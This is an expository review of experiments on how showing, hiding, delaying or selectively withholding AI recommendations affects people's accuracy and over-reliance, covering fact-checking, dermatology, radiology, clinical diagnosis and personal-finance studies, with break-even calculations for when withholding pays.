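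*Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) proposes another skin-cancer tool, which addresses misleading evidence by letting the user add evidence, remove it, or move it from the case for a diagnosis to the case against. The screen marks which items the user has confirmed and which come only from the AI. A dermatologist who notices that the software has mistaken a hair for an irregular streak could remove the streak and see what remains of the case for melanoma. This would help when the software has misread the image, but it wouldn't have helped with the misleading house, where the facts were correct and the model drew the wrong conclusion from them.

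## Showing only the sources the system found

The software behind the house-price and skin-cancer tools can give a fact too much or too little weight in favor of an answer. A designer can leave out this weighing and show only the sources, as search results or as passages copied from the pages. In the Everest example, the user would see only the search results and the two quotations.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this design by removing parts of a fact-checking assistant's output. They wanted to know how people can keep checking AI output as it becomes harder to check. Developers train and evaluate models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters can't recognise a false sentence, the model may learn to produce convincing falsehoods. An AI assistant could help the raters, but if they only copy its answers, their ratings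 add nothing to the assistant's own.

### Leaving the doubtful sentences to people

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might say that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

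The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a recommendation. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and used the most common answer. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that answer, so 60% confidence meant the runs were almost evenly split.

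The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Paid online raters, who could search the web but had no assistant, judged 75.1% correctly. A majority vote of several raters on each sentence raised this to 80.6%.

But the AI did much worse when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' answers for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest. This combination was correct on 89.3% of all the sentences, which is complementary performance, although people decided only 15% of the cases. They chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

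### What each layer added

The researchers then tested whether the assistant could help people with those 280 sentences, even though it was worse at them than people were. They compared each of nine displays to a condition without assistance, using a separate group of about 72 raters for each. The table gives the raters' individual accuracy, or the direction of the change where the paper's text gives no percentage.

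| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| The same with reasoning (two versions, one with a confidence score) | Higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and recommendation | 86% | Significantly lower |
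| The same with a confidence score | 84% | Significantly lower |
| Recommendation only | Higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| Recommendation and confidence score | Higher | Significantly lower |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite answers | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the display with search results and quotations significantly improved accuracy over all 280 sentences, from 67.3% without assistance to 73.3%. This display raised accuracy when the AI was right and did not detectably lower it when the AI was wrong. (One caption in the paper gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the accuracies in the table.)

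Adding the reasoning and the recommendation helped people more when the AI was right, but the benefit disappeared overall. Raters with that display were 69.8% accurate across the 280 sentences, which implies that they were right on only about 45% of the sentences the AI got wrong. People with no assistance were right on about 61.5% of those.

The harm was less clear when readers saw the AI's reasoning without its recommendation, but overall accuracy did not improve significantly. As with other explanation-only designs, many readers could probably tell what the AI had concluded.

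The confidence score was low for every one of these sentences, but raters who saw only the recommendation and the score still did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong.

Showing raters only the search results made no clear difference, even though they took longest with that display. They could already search the web themselves, so a list of results may have added little. The selected quotations seem to have been the useful part of the assistant's work.

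The display with two opposing outputs resembles a hypothesis-driven design, and raters who saw it had the lowest accuracy, at 64.9%. That was significantly lower than with the quotations, but not significantly lower than with no assistance. This was a poor test of showing both sides, because the display contained twice as much text as the next longest one and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue for both answers.

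The evidence for quotations is also weaker than it looks in the table. The overall improvement had a p-value of 0.023, and it was one of nine comparisons. If no display had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about one in five. Quotations were significantly better than only two of the other eight displays, the opposing outputs and the recommendation with a confidence score. When the researchers offered a bonus for accuracy, raters with quotations were right 72.4% of the time and unassisted raters 68.9%, but the difference was not significant.

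The evidence that the full recommendation misled people is stronger, because the effect appeared in several displays. If raters had been copying the AI only to save effort, paying them a bonus for correct answers should have helped. The bonus seems to have motivated people, since it made unassisted raters more accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong, but it didn't stop the reasoning and recommendation from misleading raters who saw them.

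These results also depend on how often the AI was wrong. Adding the reasoning and recommendation to the quotations raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. If those effects held, the fuller display would give higher average accuracy than quotations alone whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that fuller displays worked better than quotations on some sentences where the AI was more confident. But on those sentences the AI was more accurate than people with any kind of help, so there was little reason to involve a person if accuracy was the only goal.

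### Sound quotations behind a wrong recommendation

An AI that gets a question wrong can still give people useful sources, because the mistake can come after the search. Suppose the assistant finds accurate quotations about Everest and Chimborazo, and the one about Chimborazo shows that the sentence is false. The assistant then compares the two summits' heights above sea level and recommends "True". A rater who sees only the quotations might notice that the sentence is false, while one who also sees the reasoning may accept the wrong comparison.

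In other cases, the search itself fails, and hiding the recommendation doesn't help much. The quotations in this experiment were also not neutral, because the researchers always displayed a run that had reached the AI's final answer. When that answer was wrong, the quotations came from a run that had made the same mistake. But the raters could open the other search results and see what the assistant had left out.

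The finding that quotations did no harm when the AI was wrong is harder to interpret because of how Jain and colleagues measured over-reliance. They checked whether people did worse than unassisted raters on sentences where the AI's final recommendation was wrong. That makes sense when people see the recommendation. When people see only quotations, the measure combines cases where the quotations were sound with cases where they were misleading.

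For example, suppose the AI is wrong about 100 sentences, but its quotations are sound for 60 of them. Accuracy might rise by 10 percentage points on those 60 and fall by 9 points on the other 40. The average gain would be 2.4 points, close to the change in the experiment, but it would not show that people relied too much on the misleading quotations.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A better test would have fact-checkers label each quotation as sound, incomplete or misleading, and then measure people's accuracy separately for each kind. The researchers could also have missed a small loss of accuracy, because the AI was wrong about only some 110 of the 280 sentences. Judging by the margins of error for the other displays, quotations could have lowered accuracy on these sentences by about five points undetected.

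### Practice made the help less useful

The researchers ran the quotation display again with more raters, including people who had taken part before, to combine several people's answers on each sentence. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on the 280 sentences, and their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Using this vote for the 280 sentences and the AI's answers for the rest was 91.3% accurate over the whole set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the earlier combination with unassisted people.

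A later wave of the study suggests that practice, and not just the quotations, contributed to the gain from 89.3% to 91.3%. By then, unassisted raters from the same pool had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the whole set. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, their accuracy had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, about the same as earlier raters had achieved with quotations.

Quotations no longer made a significant difference to these practised raters. The fullest display, with the reasoning, recommendation and confidence score, now lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Combining their majority votes with the AI's answers gave similar results:

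| What practised raters had | Accuracy of people and AI combined |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Reasoning and recommendation as well | 89.3% |
| Confidence score as well | 88.9% |

The study's best-supported benefit therefore comes from giving people the sentences the AI is unsure about. Quotations may help beginners rate those sentences, but they added only 0.2 percentage points once people had practice. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers need to keep testing their displays as raters improve.

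The study can't show exactly how much of the improvement came from practice, because some raters had also done fact-checking tasks for other teams and weaker raters may have stopped taking part. Whatever the cause, a display that helps new staff may be useless or harmful to the people who stay.

A newer model would probably get more of the 280 sentences right, and people would then need to do better than it on the remaining doubtful cases. Some of the researchers have since left Google DeepMind to work on this full time at Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial grant of $11 million. It plans to spend its first six months building better "judges", which may be people, AI systems or combinations of the two.

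### Passages compared with written explanations

An earlier experiment had already found that retrieved passages mislead people less than a language model's explanation. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia so that they would be hard to check. Each group of 16 workers saw something different:

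| What people saw besides the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's answer and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| An explanation for each answer | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's answer and explanation | 87% | 43% |

ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, based its explanations on the same passages that the other workers read. It judged 78% of the claims correctly. People's overall accuracy was almost the same with the passages (73%) as with ChatGPT's explanation (74%), but they took about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation. When ChatGPT was wrong, people made more mistakes with its explanation than with the passages.

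Showing people explanations for both answers helped them resist ChatGPT's errors but made them less accurate when it was right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for wins, when he ranked fifth. In its explanation supporting the claim, ChatGPT simply asserted that he ranked third and attributed this to Wikipedia. A passage copied from Wikipedia could not have contained that invention. In some other pairs of explanations, both supported the same answer.

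Si and colleagues conclude that adding an explanation to the passages offers no benefit. But judging from their averages, people who saw both were right roughly 76% of the time, slightly more often than those who saw only passages. With 16 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance, but the experiment was also too small to rule out a useful gain.

The search found every sentence needed to check a claim only 81.5% of the time. When any were missing, both ChatGPT and the people were less accurate. A newer system might find better passages and write more accurate explanations, but its remaining mistakes could also be harder to notice.

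Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar pattern in a more common kind of oversight, checking information that an AI has extracted from a document. In their study, 162 members of the public received news articles about conserving threatened animals and answers to questions such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants checked the answers using the full article, three passages from it, or a language model's explanation.

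People in this experiment had to see the first AI's answer in order to review it. The experiment withheld from two of the groups a second AI's assessment of the first AI's work. Irons and colleagues report overall accuracy and how often people accepted an answer, which is enough to estimate people's accuracy on right and wrong answers separately.

| What people used | Seconds per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Overall accuracy |
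|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 74% | 85.7% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 84% | 81% | 83.1% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 40% | 80.8% |

People were fastest with the explanation, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. But people with the explanation missed well over half of the errors they were there to catch. People with passages caught far more of those errors but also rejected more correct answers.

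This comparison exaggerates the danger of a second opinion, because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. It sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead, but it mostly defended the answers. Participants had been told that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct and explain its assessment. A model that actually checked for errors would probably have done less harm.

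Software chose the passages because they shared words with the question and the answer. This works well when the answer is a location but less well when it summarizes the whole article. When the answer was a list or a summary, people did best with the full article, although its advantage over the passages was not statistically significant. An auditor may need only the relevant paragraph to check a single figure, but may have to read the whole contract to check a summary of it.

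### Whether people read the sources

Showing only sources can't work if people don't read them. In an earlier experiment with a question-answering system, people clicked on at least one of its links to outside sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found that people were much more interested in sources that were on the same screen.

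The study's 208 participants each saw eight claims with an AI's answer and its level of certainty. The AI was right about half of the claims. Some participants also saw an explanation of the answer, some saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and some saw neither. Everyone could click to reveal two source documents, then chose between using the AI's answer and doing more research.

Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three never opened any. Participants said they used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other kind of information. They accepted the AI's answer 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed these rates.

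The AI's answer was always visible, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened without it. Everyone also had the documents, so it's hard to tell whether they were why people could reject wrong answers. But explanations seem to have replaced some reading. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

In a pilot study, Warren and colleagues first asked people to decide whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. People often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's answer and explanation, so the researchers changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim to make them pay more attention to the AI. Only three people tried the original version, but their behavior suggests that hiding a recommendation may change little when people have a short, readable source and enough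 time to read it.

Warren and colleagues also left out the sources' names so that people's opinions of particular publishers wouldn't affect the results. Participants complained about this and looked for other signs of reliability, especially statistics. One participant said they usually sided with the AI when the documents had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen identified the sources. A designer who removes the recommendation should therefore show where each passage comes from. Otherwise, people may trust a misleading passage because it contains numbers.

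## Showing the recommendation later, on request or only sometimes

A designer who hides a recommendation for good also gives up its help on the cases where it is right. The alternative is to control when people see it. With the auditor and her fraud tool, there are four ways to do this:

- The auditor records her own answer, then sees the tool's and may change hers (a human-first design).
- The recommendation appears after a fixed wait, during which she can study the invoice.
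- The recommendation appears only if she presses a button.
- The tool gives a recommendation on some invoices and none on others. Researchers call this abstention.

Asking her for an answer, making her wait and adding a button are all meant to get her to think about the invoice before she sees the flag. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. Abstention is usually meant to hold back the recommendations most likely to be wrong.

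All four procedures also give her a chance to settle on her own answer, which can become an anchor too and lead her to reject a correct flag. Experiments on them therefore have to count the good recommendations people reject as well as the bad ones they accept.

### A first answer, a wait and a button

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared these three devices with showing the recommendation immediately. In the study, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient that had a similar flavour. For each choice, they selected from a list of about ten options.

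A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. It also estimated how much each swap would cut carbohydrates and how similar the flavours were. Participants saw the suggestions and estimates immediately, after 30 seconds, only if they asked, or after giving their own answer. Others had no AI. Each person tried two designs, with 12 scored meals in each.

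The three delaying designs did not differ significantly, and Buçinca and colleagues mostly report them as one group. Only about 44 people tried each design, so the experiment can't show which is best. The table gives the share of meals in which people picked the right ingredient to remove. The figures for when the AI was right are estimates calculated from the other two columns.

| | AI wrong | AI right (estimated) | All meals |
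|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Recommendation at once | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| First answer, wait or button | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Delaying the recommendation reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove from a meal, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 48% of the time if the design delayed it. Even with the delay, they did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI.

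Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people with a delaying design also rejected some good advice. If the estimates are right, the delaying designs raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. On those figures, showing the recommendation at once would have given better average accuracy if the AI was right more than about 80% of the time.

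The results were weaker for the complete answer, which also required choosing the best replacement. People got this right for 9% of the meals the AI got wrong, up from 3% when they saw the recommendation immediately, but over-reliance did not fall significantly (from 30% to 26%). The improvement came mainly from people who enjoy effortful thinking, whose score rose from 2% to 11%. Other people's score rose from 3% to 6%, which could easily be due to chance.

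Users rated the delaying designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system. These last two differences were not significant overall, but they were among people who enjoy thinking, the group that benefited most.

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people perform best with the designs they like least. Their main evidence is that the more a person trusted and liked the system, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. But someone who trusts an AI will probably follow more of its mistakes whatever the design, so this correlation doesn't show that delaying the recommendation works only if it annoys people.

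### Radiologists who rarely changed their answers

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the human-first design on 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. The AI gave its confidence for every finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or higher. Eleven of the radiologists saw this output with the X-ray. The other eight first recorded their own answers, then clicked to see the output and could revise. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the image earlier had reported it.

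The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer made 10,560 judgements and changed 70 of them. Even when they disagreed with the AI, they changed their answers only about 5% of the time. Nearly all the changes were towards the AI's answer.

These radiologists probably should have changed more of their answers. The AI was right on 94% of the findings, the radiologists were right on 90%, and their final answers matched the AI's 89% of the time. Those figures imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements.

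This result is consistent with radiologists anchoring on their own answers, but there are other explanations. Radiologists who had just filled in 33 answers may not have wanted to reopen them. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the effort of interrupting and restarting a finished task may explain why the radiologists disregarded late advice. Many also spent little time looking at the AI's output. Some thought the tool was often inaccurate and might have ignored it whenever it appeared.

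The radiologists who saw the AI's output at once seem to have anchored on its flags. The best evidence comes from findings close to the 60% cut-off:

| AI's confidence in the finding | Reported by radiologists who saw the AI at once | Reported by radiologists who answered first |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| 60% to 65% (flag) | 48% | 40% |

Findings on either side of the cut-off should look fairly similar on an X-ray. The radiologists who answered before seeing the flags rarely revised their answers, so most of their 15-point rise must reflect differences between the findings rather than the flags. The rise was 28 points among those who saw the flags from the start, and the flags are the most likely reason for the extra 13 points.

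This influence was mostly limited to less serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that did not need urgent care, radiologists reported it 76% of the time if they saw the flag at once and 65% if they answered before seeing it. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked harder when an animal's life could depend on the answer.

Neither order clearly made radiologists more accurate. Those who saw the AI at once were right 91% of the time, compared with 90% for those who answered first. These percentages are a poor measure of skill, since only 7% of the findings were present and a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. Fogliato and colleagues also looked at findings that radiologists seldom dispute. On these, radiologists who saw the AI at once did slightly better when it was right (96% against 94%) and slightly worse when it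 was wrong (62% against 66%). The study had so few radiologists that differences this small could be due to chance.

Answering first did not take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. But radiologists who answered first found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, and rated it much lower for speeding up their work.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output were also less likely to treat a disagreement with it as a reason for doubt. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion only 9% of the time, compared with 22% for radiologists who had seen the output at once. This could be a loss for a clinic, because asking a colleague is a way to use the AI's disagreement without simply accepting its answer.

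### Doctors who answered before or after a language model

Doctors were much more willing to revise their answers in a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026 as *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed next steps.

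The researchers randomly assigned 27 doctors to see an analysis by a customised version of GPT-4 before answering. The other 43 answered using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the same system. It produced its own analysis and a table comparing that analysis with the doctor's answers, with a short critique of each diagnosis. These doctors then had to revise or confirm their answers. The doctors who saw the analysis first could also ask for the comparison, and both groups could discuss the case with the model.

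| Answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before they used the model | 75% |
| Doctors who used the model second | 82% |
| Doctors who used the model first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the model alone.)

The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 in favour of seeing the model first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the model first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This is some evidence against making doctors answer first, although Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory.

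Among doctors who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Many of the unchanged scores could not have risen, because 61 were full marks before the doctor saw the model's analysis. No group reviewed its answers without the model, so some of the gains may have come from taking a second look.

The doctors may have revised more than the veterinary radiologists because the model criticised their specific answers and the procedure required them to respond. A radiologist who disagreed with a red triangle could move on to the next image. The cases and the systems also differed, so this comparison can't show that the critique caused the additional revisions.

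The order also affected the model. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but those answers were already in the text it received. Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each group and compared the model's output with the first answers of doctors who had worked unaided. The model's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of cases when it had received the doctor's answers, and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

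The researchers chose this analysis after noticing the pattern in the transcripts. It covers only two of the six cases, and another language model judged which answers matched. Still, a gap of 48% to 3% is hard to explain by chance. A doctor in this position may take the model's agreement as independent confirmation when it partly reflects her own first answer, which can then influence the result both directly and through the model.

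A developer can prevent this by having the software run the model on the case alone and save the output before adding the doctor's answer. The trial therefore doesn't show how well it would work for doctors to answer first and then see an independent second opinion.

### What people read after answering

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that most people did not read every explanation in detail, even though they had to answer first, which is also supposed to make people read explanations more carefully. The study analysed 283 online participants, who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave an answer, saw the prediction of an AI that was 73% accurate, and then gave a final answer. Most also saw an explanation, as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

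For some participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling them to choose the incorrect answer. Of those who saw it, 87% did not follow it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's output. Yet accuracy rose from 65.5% before people saw the AI's prediction to 72.3% afterwards, almost as high as the AI's own.

The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest case, and everyone who saw it had already answered correctly and then learned that the AI agreed. People generally spent about 46% less time on the final decision when the AI agreed with them. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people may read explanations closely only when they expect to learn something new, such as why the AI disagrees.

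If so, people who answer first use the recommendation as a quick check on their own view. This would also fit Gajos and Mamykina's experiment, in which people who chose a meal first learned little from the AI's explanation. Answering first is unlikely to expose a mistake that the person and the AI both make, since Spillner and colleagues' participants abandoned an answer that the AI agreed with in only 0.68% of cases.

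### Giving advice on only some cases

A system that abstains gives no recommendation at all on some cases, rather than giving it later. This could make people value the remaining advice more, or make them lose faith in the system. In an experiment reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), which of these happened seems to have depended on how expert people considered themselves.

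The 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants answered each one before seeing the AI's response, and could then change their answer. One group received advice every time. The other group learned that the AI would give advice only when its input seemed beneficial, and it displayed "No advice available" for two of the four decisions from the third to the sixth.

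The researchers measured acceptance on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice. The AI always recommended a good option that differed from the participant's first choice, so accepting the advice meant switching.

| Participants | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 115 with the highest ratings of their own financial expertise | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
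| The other 340 | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

The difference between the two kinds of participant was significant, but the drop among those who felt less expert was not. The average effect across all participants was close to zero, so a company that looked only at the average across its users would probably conclude that abstention made no difference.

Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from accepting advice less often over time. When their first answer was wrong, the two groups of experts accepted advice about equally often before the first abstention (61% and 57%). Afterwards, experts whose AI sometimes abstained accepted it 67% of the time, while those who always got advice accepted it 41% of the time. The second group therefore usually kept a wrong answer even though the AI recommended a good one. These figures come from only 182 answers, and the decline among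 experts who always got advice falls just short of statistical significance.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement. Experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), but the researchers estimate that the reduced effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point increase in acceptance.

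The comparison may also make abstention look better than it is. In cases where one group got no advice, the other was advised to pick a different good option even if their first choice was already good. Experts may have grown tired of these pointless corrections more than of advice in general. But the researchers checked for this and found that experts who met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later.

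The AI abstained at random and never gave bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether abstention reduces over-reliance. A real system would abstain when it was unsure, which would make its remaining advice more accurate. The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which people judged the sentences the AI was unsure about, is better evidence of how much abstaining when unsure can improve accuracy.

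### Finding out whether people are stuck on their own answer

Each procedure would show this failure in a different way, always on cases where the system is right:

| Procedure | Sign that people are holding on to their own answer |
|---|---|
| Answer first | People keep wrong first answers, and end up wrong more often than people who see the recommendation at once |
| Wait | The longer the wait, the less often people accept correct recommendations |
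| On request | People with a wrong answer don't ask for the recommendation, or ask for it and keep their answer |
| Only on some cases | When there is a recommendation, people reject it more often than people who always get one |

Testing whether answering first makes people stick to wrong answers requires a comparison group that sees the recommendation from the start. Suppose 100 auditors judge a fraudulent invoice without help, and 40 call it honest. The tool then correctly flags it, and 30 of the 40 keep their answer. If only 15 of another 100 auditors call the invoice honest when they see the flag from the start, answering first seems to have led to about 15 more wrong answers. If 30 of them do, the order made no difference, and the invoice is probably just convincing. The dermatology experiments were much like this second case, with similar final accuracy whether people saw the recommendation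 before or after giving their own answer.

Even a clear difference could come from reluctance to redo work. In the finance experiment, the participant's first choice was still selected when the advice appeared, so keeping it was easier than changing it. A researcher could test this by clearing the form for half the participants, so that they had to enter their final answer again. If they accepted more good advice than the other half, the effort of changing an answer would be part of the reason people kept their first choice.

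Delaying the recommendation is harder to study, because people may settle on an answer during the delay without recording it. Asking them to record it would turn the delay into a human-first design, so a researcher has to vary the length of the delay instead.

When people have to press a button to see the recommendation, those who need it most may be the least likely to ask for it, since someone who is confident and wrong sees no reason to check. The software should save every recommendation, including those nobody asks for, so that the organisation can later count how many mistakes the unseen ones would have corrected.

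When a tool can abstain, the cases it leaves without advice need a further check. An auditor who is used to seeing flags may assume that an invoice with no recommendation is clean, when the tool abstained because it could not classify the invoice.

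## Working out and testing whether withholding pays

Hiding or delaying a recommendation usually prevents some over-reliance but causes some under-reliance, so whether it helps depends on how often the system is right.

### The break-even point

Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as "fraudulent" and "honest". Anyone who disagrees with a wrong recommendation is then correct. If the AI is right on a share p of the cases, and people under-rely at a rate u and over-rely at a rate o, their accuracy is

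accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o)

The first half counts cases where the AI is right and the person agrees with it, and the second half counts cases where the AI is wrong and the person disagrees.

Le and colleagues measured u and o for three designs in their house-price experiment. They did not work out a break-even point, so the sums here are rough arithmetic from their averages. When the model was right, the hypothesis-driven design cost 6.6 percentage points of accuracy compared with the recommendation (under-reliance of 24.4% instead of 17.8%). When the model was wrong, it gained 20.6 points (over-reliance of 53.3% instead of 73.9%). The two designs are level when

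6.6 × p = 20.6 × (1 − p)

which makes p about 76%. The hypothesis-driven design is better below that figure, and the recommendation is better above it.

Compared with showing the recommendation, the explanation-only design lowered accuracy by 23.4 points when the model was right and raised it by 19.7 points when the model was wrong. It therefore improves accuracy overall only if the model is right less than about 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random between two equally common answers. On these rates, the explanation-only design is a poor way to improve accuracy, although its unlabelled charts were unusually hard to read.

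The 76% is also imprecise, because sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 60% to 90%. The recommendation group saw a chart of evidence for the model's answer as well, so the comparison is not with a recommendation alone.

The houses had three possible prices, so someone who rejects a wrong "low" may choose "medium" when the right answer is "high". If people who reject a wrong recommendation pick the right answer half the time, the gain from the hypothesis-driven design shrinks from 20.6 points to 10.3, and the break-even point falls from 76% to about 61%.

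Choosing at random between the two remaining prices would give the right answer half the time, but the true share may differ between designs. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people chose from about ten ingredients. Among those who rejected a wrong suggestion, people who had seen it immediately picked the right ingredient less than a quarter of the time, while people who had seen it after a delay did so about half the time. If the house-price groups had differed in the same way, the break-even point would be about 73%. Researchers can measure the share directly by recording which answers people give.

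### Why reliance may change

These calculations treat u and o as fixed. The participants judged only 12 houses and did not know how many the model got right, but an auditor who uses a tool for months will form a view of its accuracy and may follow a better tool more often.

The evidence that people adjust in this way is mixed. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) compared people's reactions to a more accurate and a less accurate model that judged whether someone was being deceptive. Overall, the model's accuracy did not affect how far people departed from its ratings. When the verdict was "deceptive", they departed a little further from the less accurate model (an average of 21.8 against 17.0), but when it was "truthful", they departed further from the more accurate one.

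If people do adjust, the break-even point could move a long way. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory to measure separately how well people tell right advice from wrong (d′) and how reluctant they are to take advice at all (c). The house-price rates give a d′ of about 0.61 for the hypothesis-driven group and 0.28 for the recommendation group. Suppose the hypothesis-driven group came to trust the evidence enough to give the model's right answers as often as the recommendation group did, 82% of the time. With the same d′, they would give its wrong answers about 62% of the time, well below the recommendation group's 74%. The hypothesis-driven design would then be at least as good however accurate the model was.

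That may be too hopeful, because d′ could also change. A more accurate AI will probably make fewer obvious mistakes, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to notice.

### The AI's accuracy in the experiment

Researchers often choose how accurate the AI in an experiment will be, and this choice can determine which design scores best. The table uses the two-answer formula and the house-price rates to calculate how the same behaviour would have scored at the AI accuracy in several experiments. These scores are not the experiments' findings.

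| AI's accuracy | Where an AI had this accuracy | Recommendation | Explanation-only | Hypothesis-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Gajos and Mamykina (pairs of meals) | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| 75% | Buçinca and colleagues (ingredients), Kornowicz (incomes) | 68.2% | 55.5% | 68.4% |
| 70% | Benk and Miller (word puzzles) | 65.4% | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| 60.5% | Jain and colleagues (doubtful sentences) | 60.1% | 53.6% | 64.2% |
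| 50% | Le and colleagues (house prices) | 54.2% | 52.3% | 61.1% |

The hypothesis-driven design comes out seven points ahead when the AI is right half the time and about seven points behind when it is always right, even though people behave the same way in both cases. A company could not tell from either experiment's headline result what to expect from an AI that is right 90% of the time.

The relevant accuracy is the AI's accuracy on the cases that people will judge. The fact-checking AI was right often enough overall to favour showing its recommendation, but not often enough on the doubtful sentences that Jain and colleagues left for people to judge.

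The type of error matters as well as the number. Half of the house-price model's mistakes were confident ones, which are the hardest to notice from the evidence. A well-calibrated model would make fewer of them.

Other experiments have similar break-even points, at about 74% for the fact-checking quotations, about 80% for delaying the suggested ingredient, and about 70% for the Wikipedia passages that Si and colleagues compared with ChatGPT's explanations. In all of these, as with the house prices, the more cautious design gained about 20 points when the AI was wrong and lost 5 to 8 points when it was right.

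The close agreement is probably partly luck, given the margins of error. Some results also don't fit. The AI was correct about three-quarters of the time in both the income experiment and the emergency simulations by Mastrianni and colleagues. In both, people did better when they saw the recommendation, though neither difference was statistically significant. Still, a designer whose AI is right nine times in ten should expect withholding to lower average accuracy unless a test shows otherwise.

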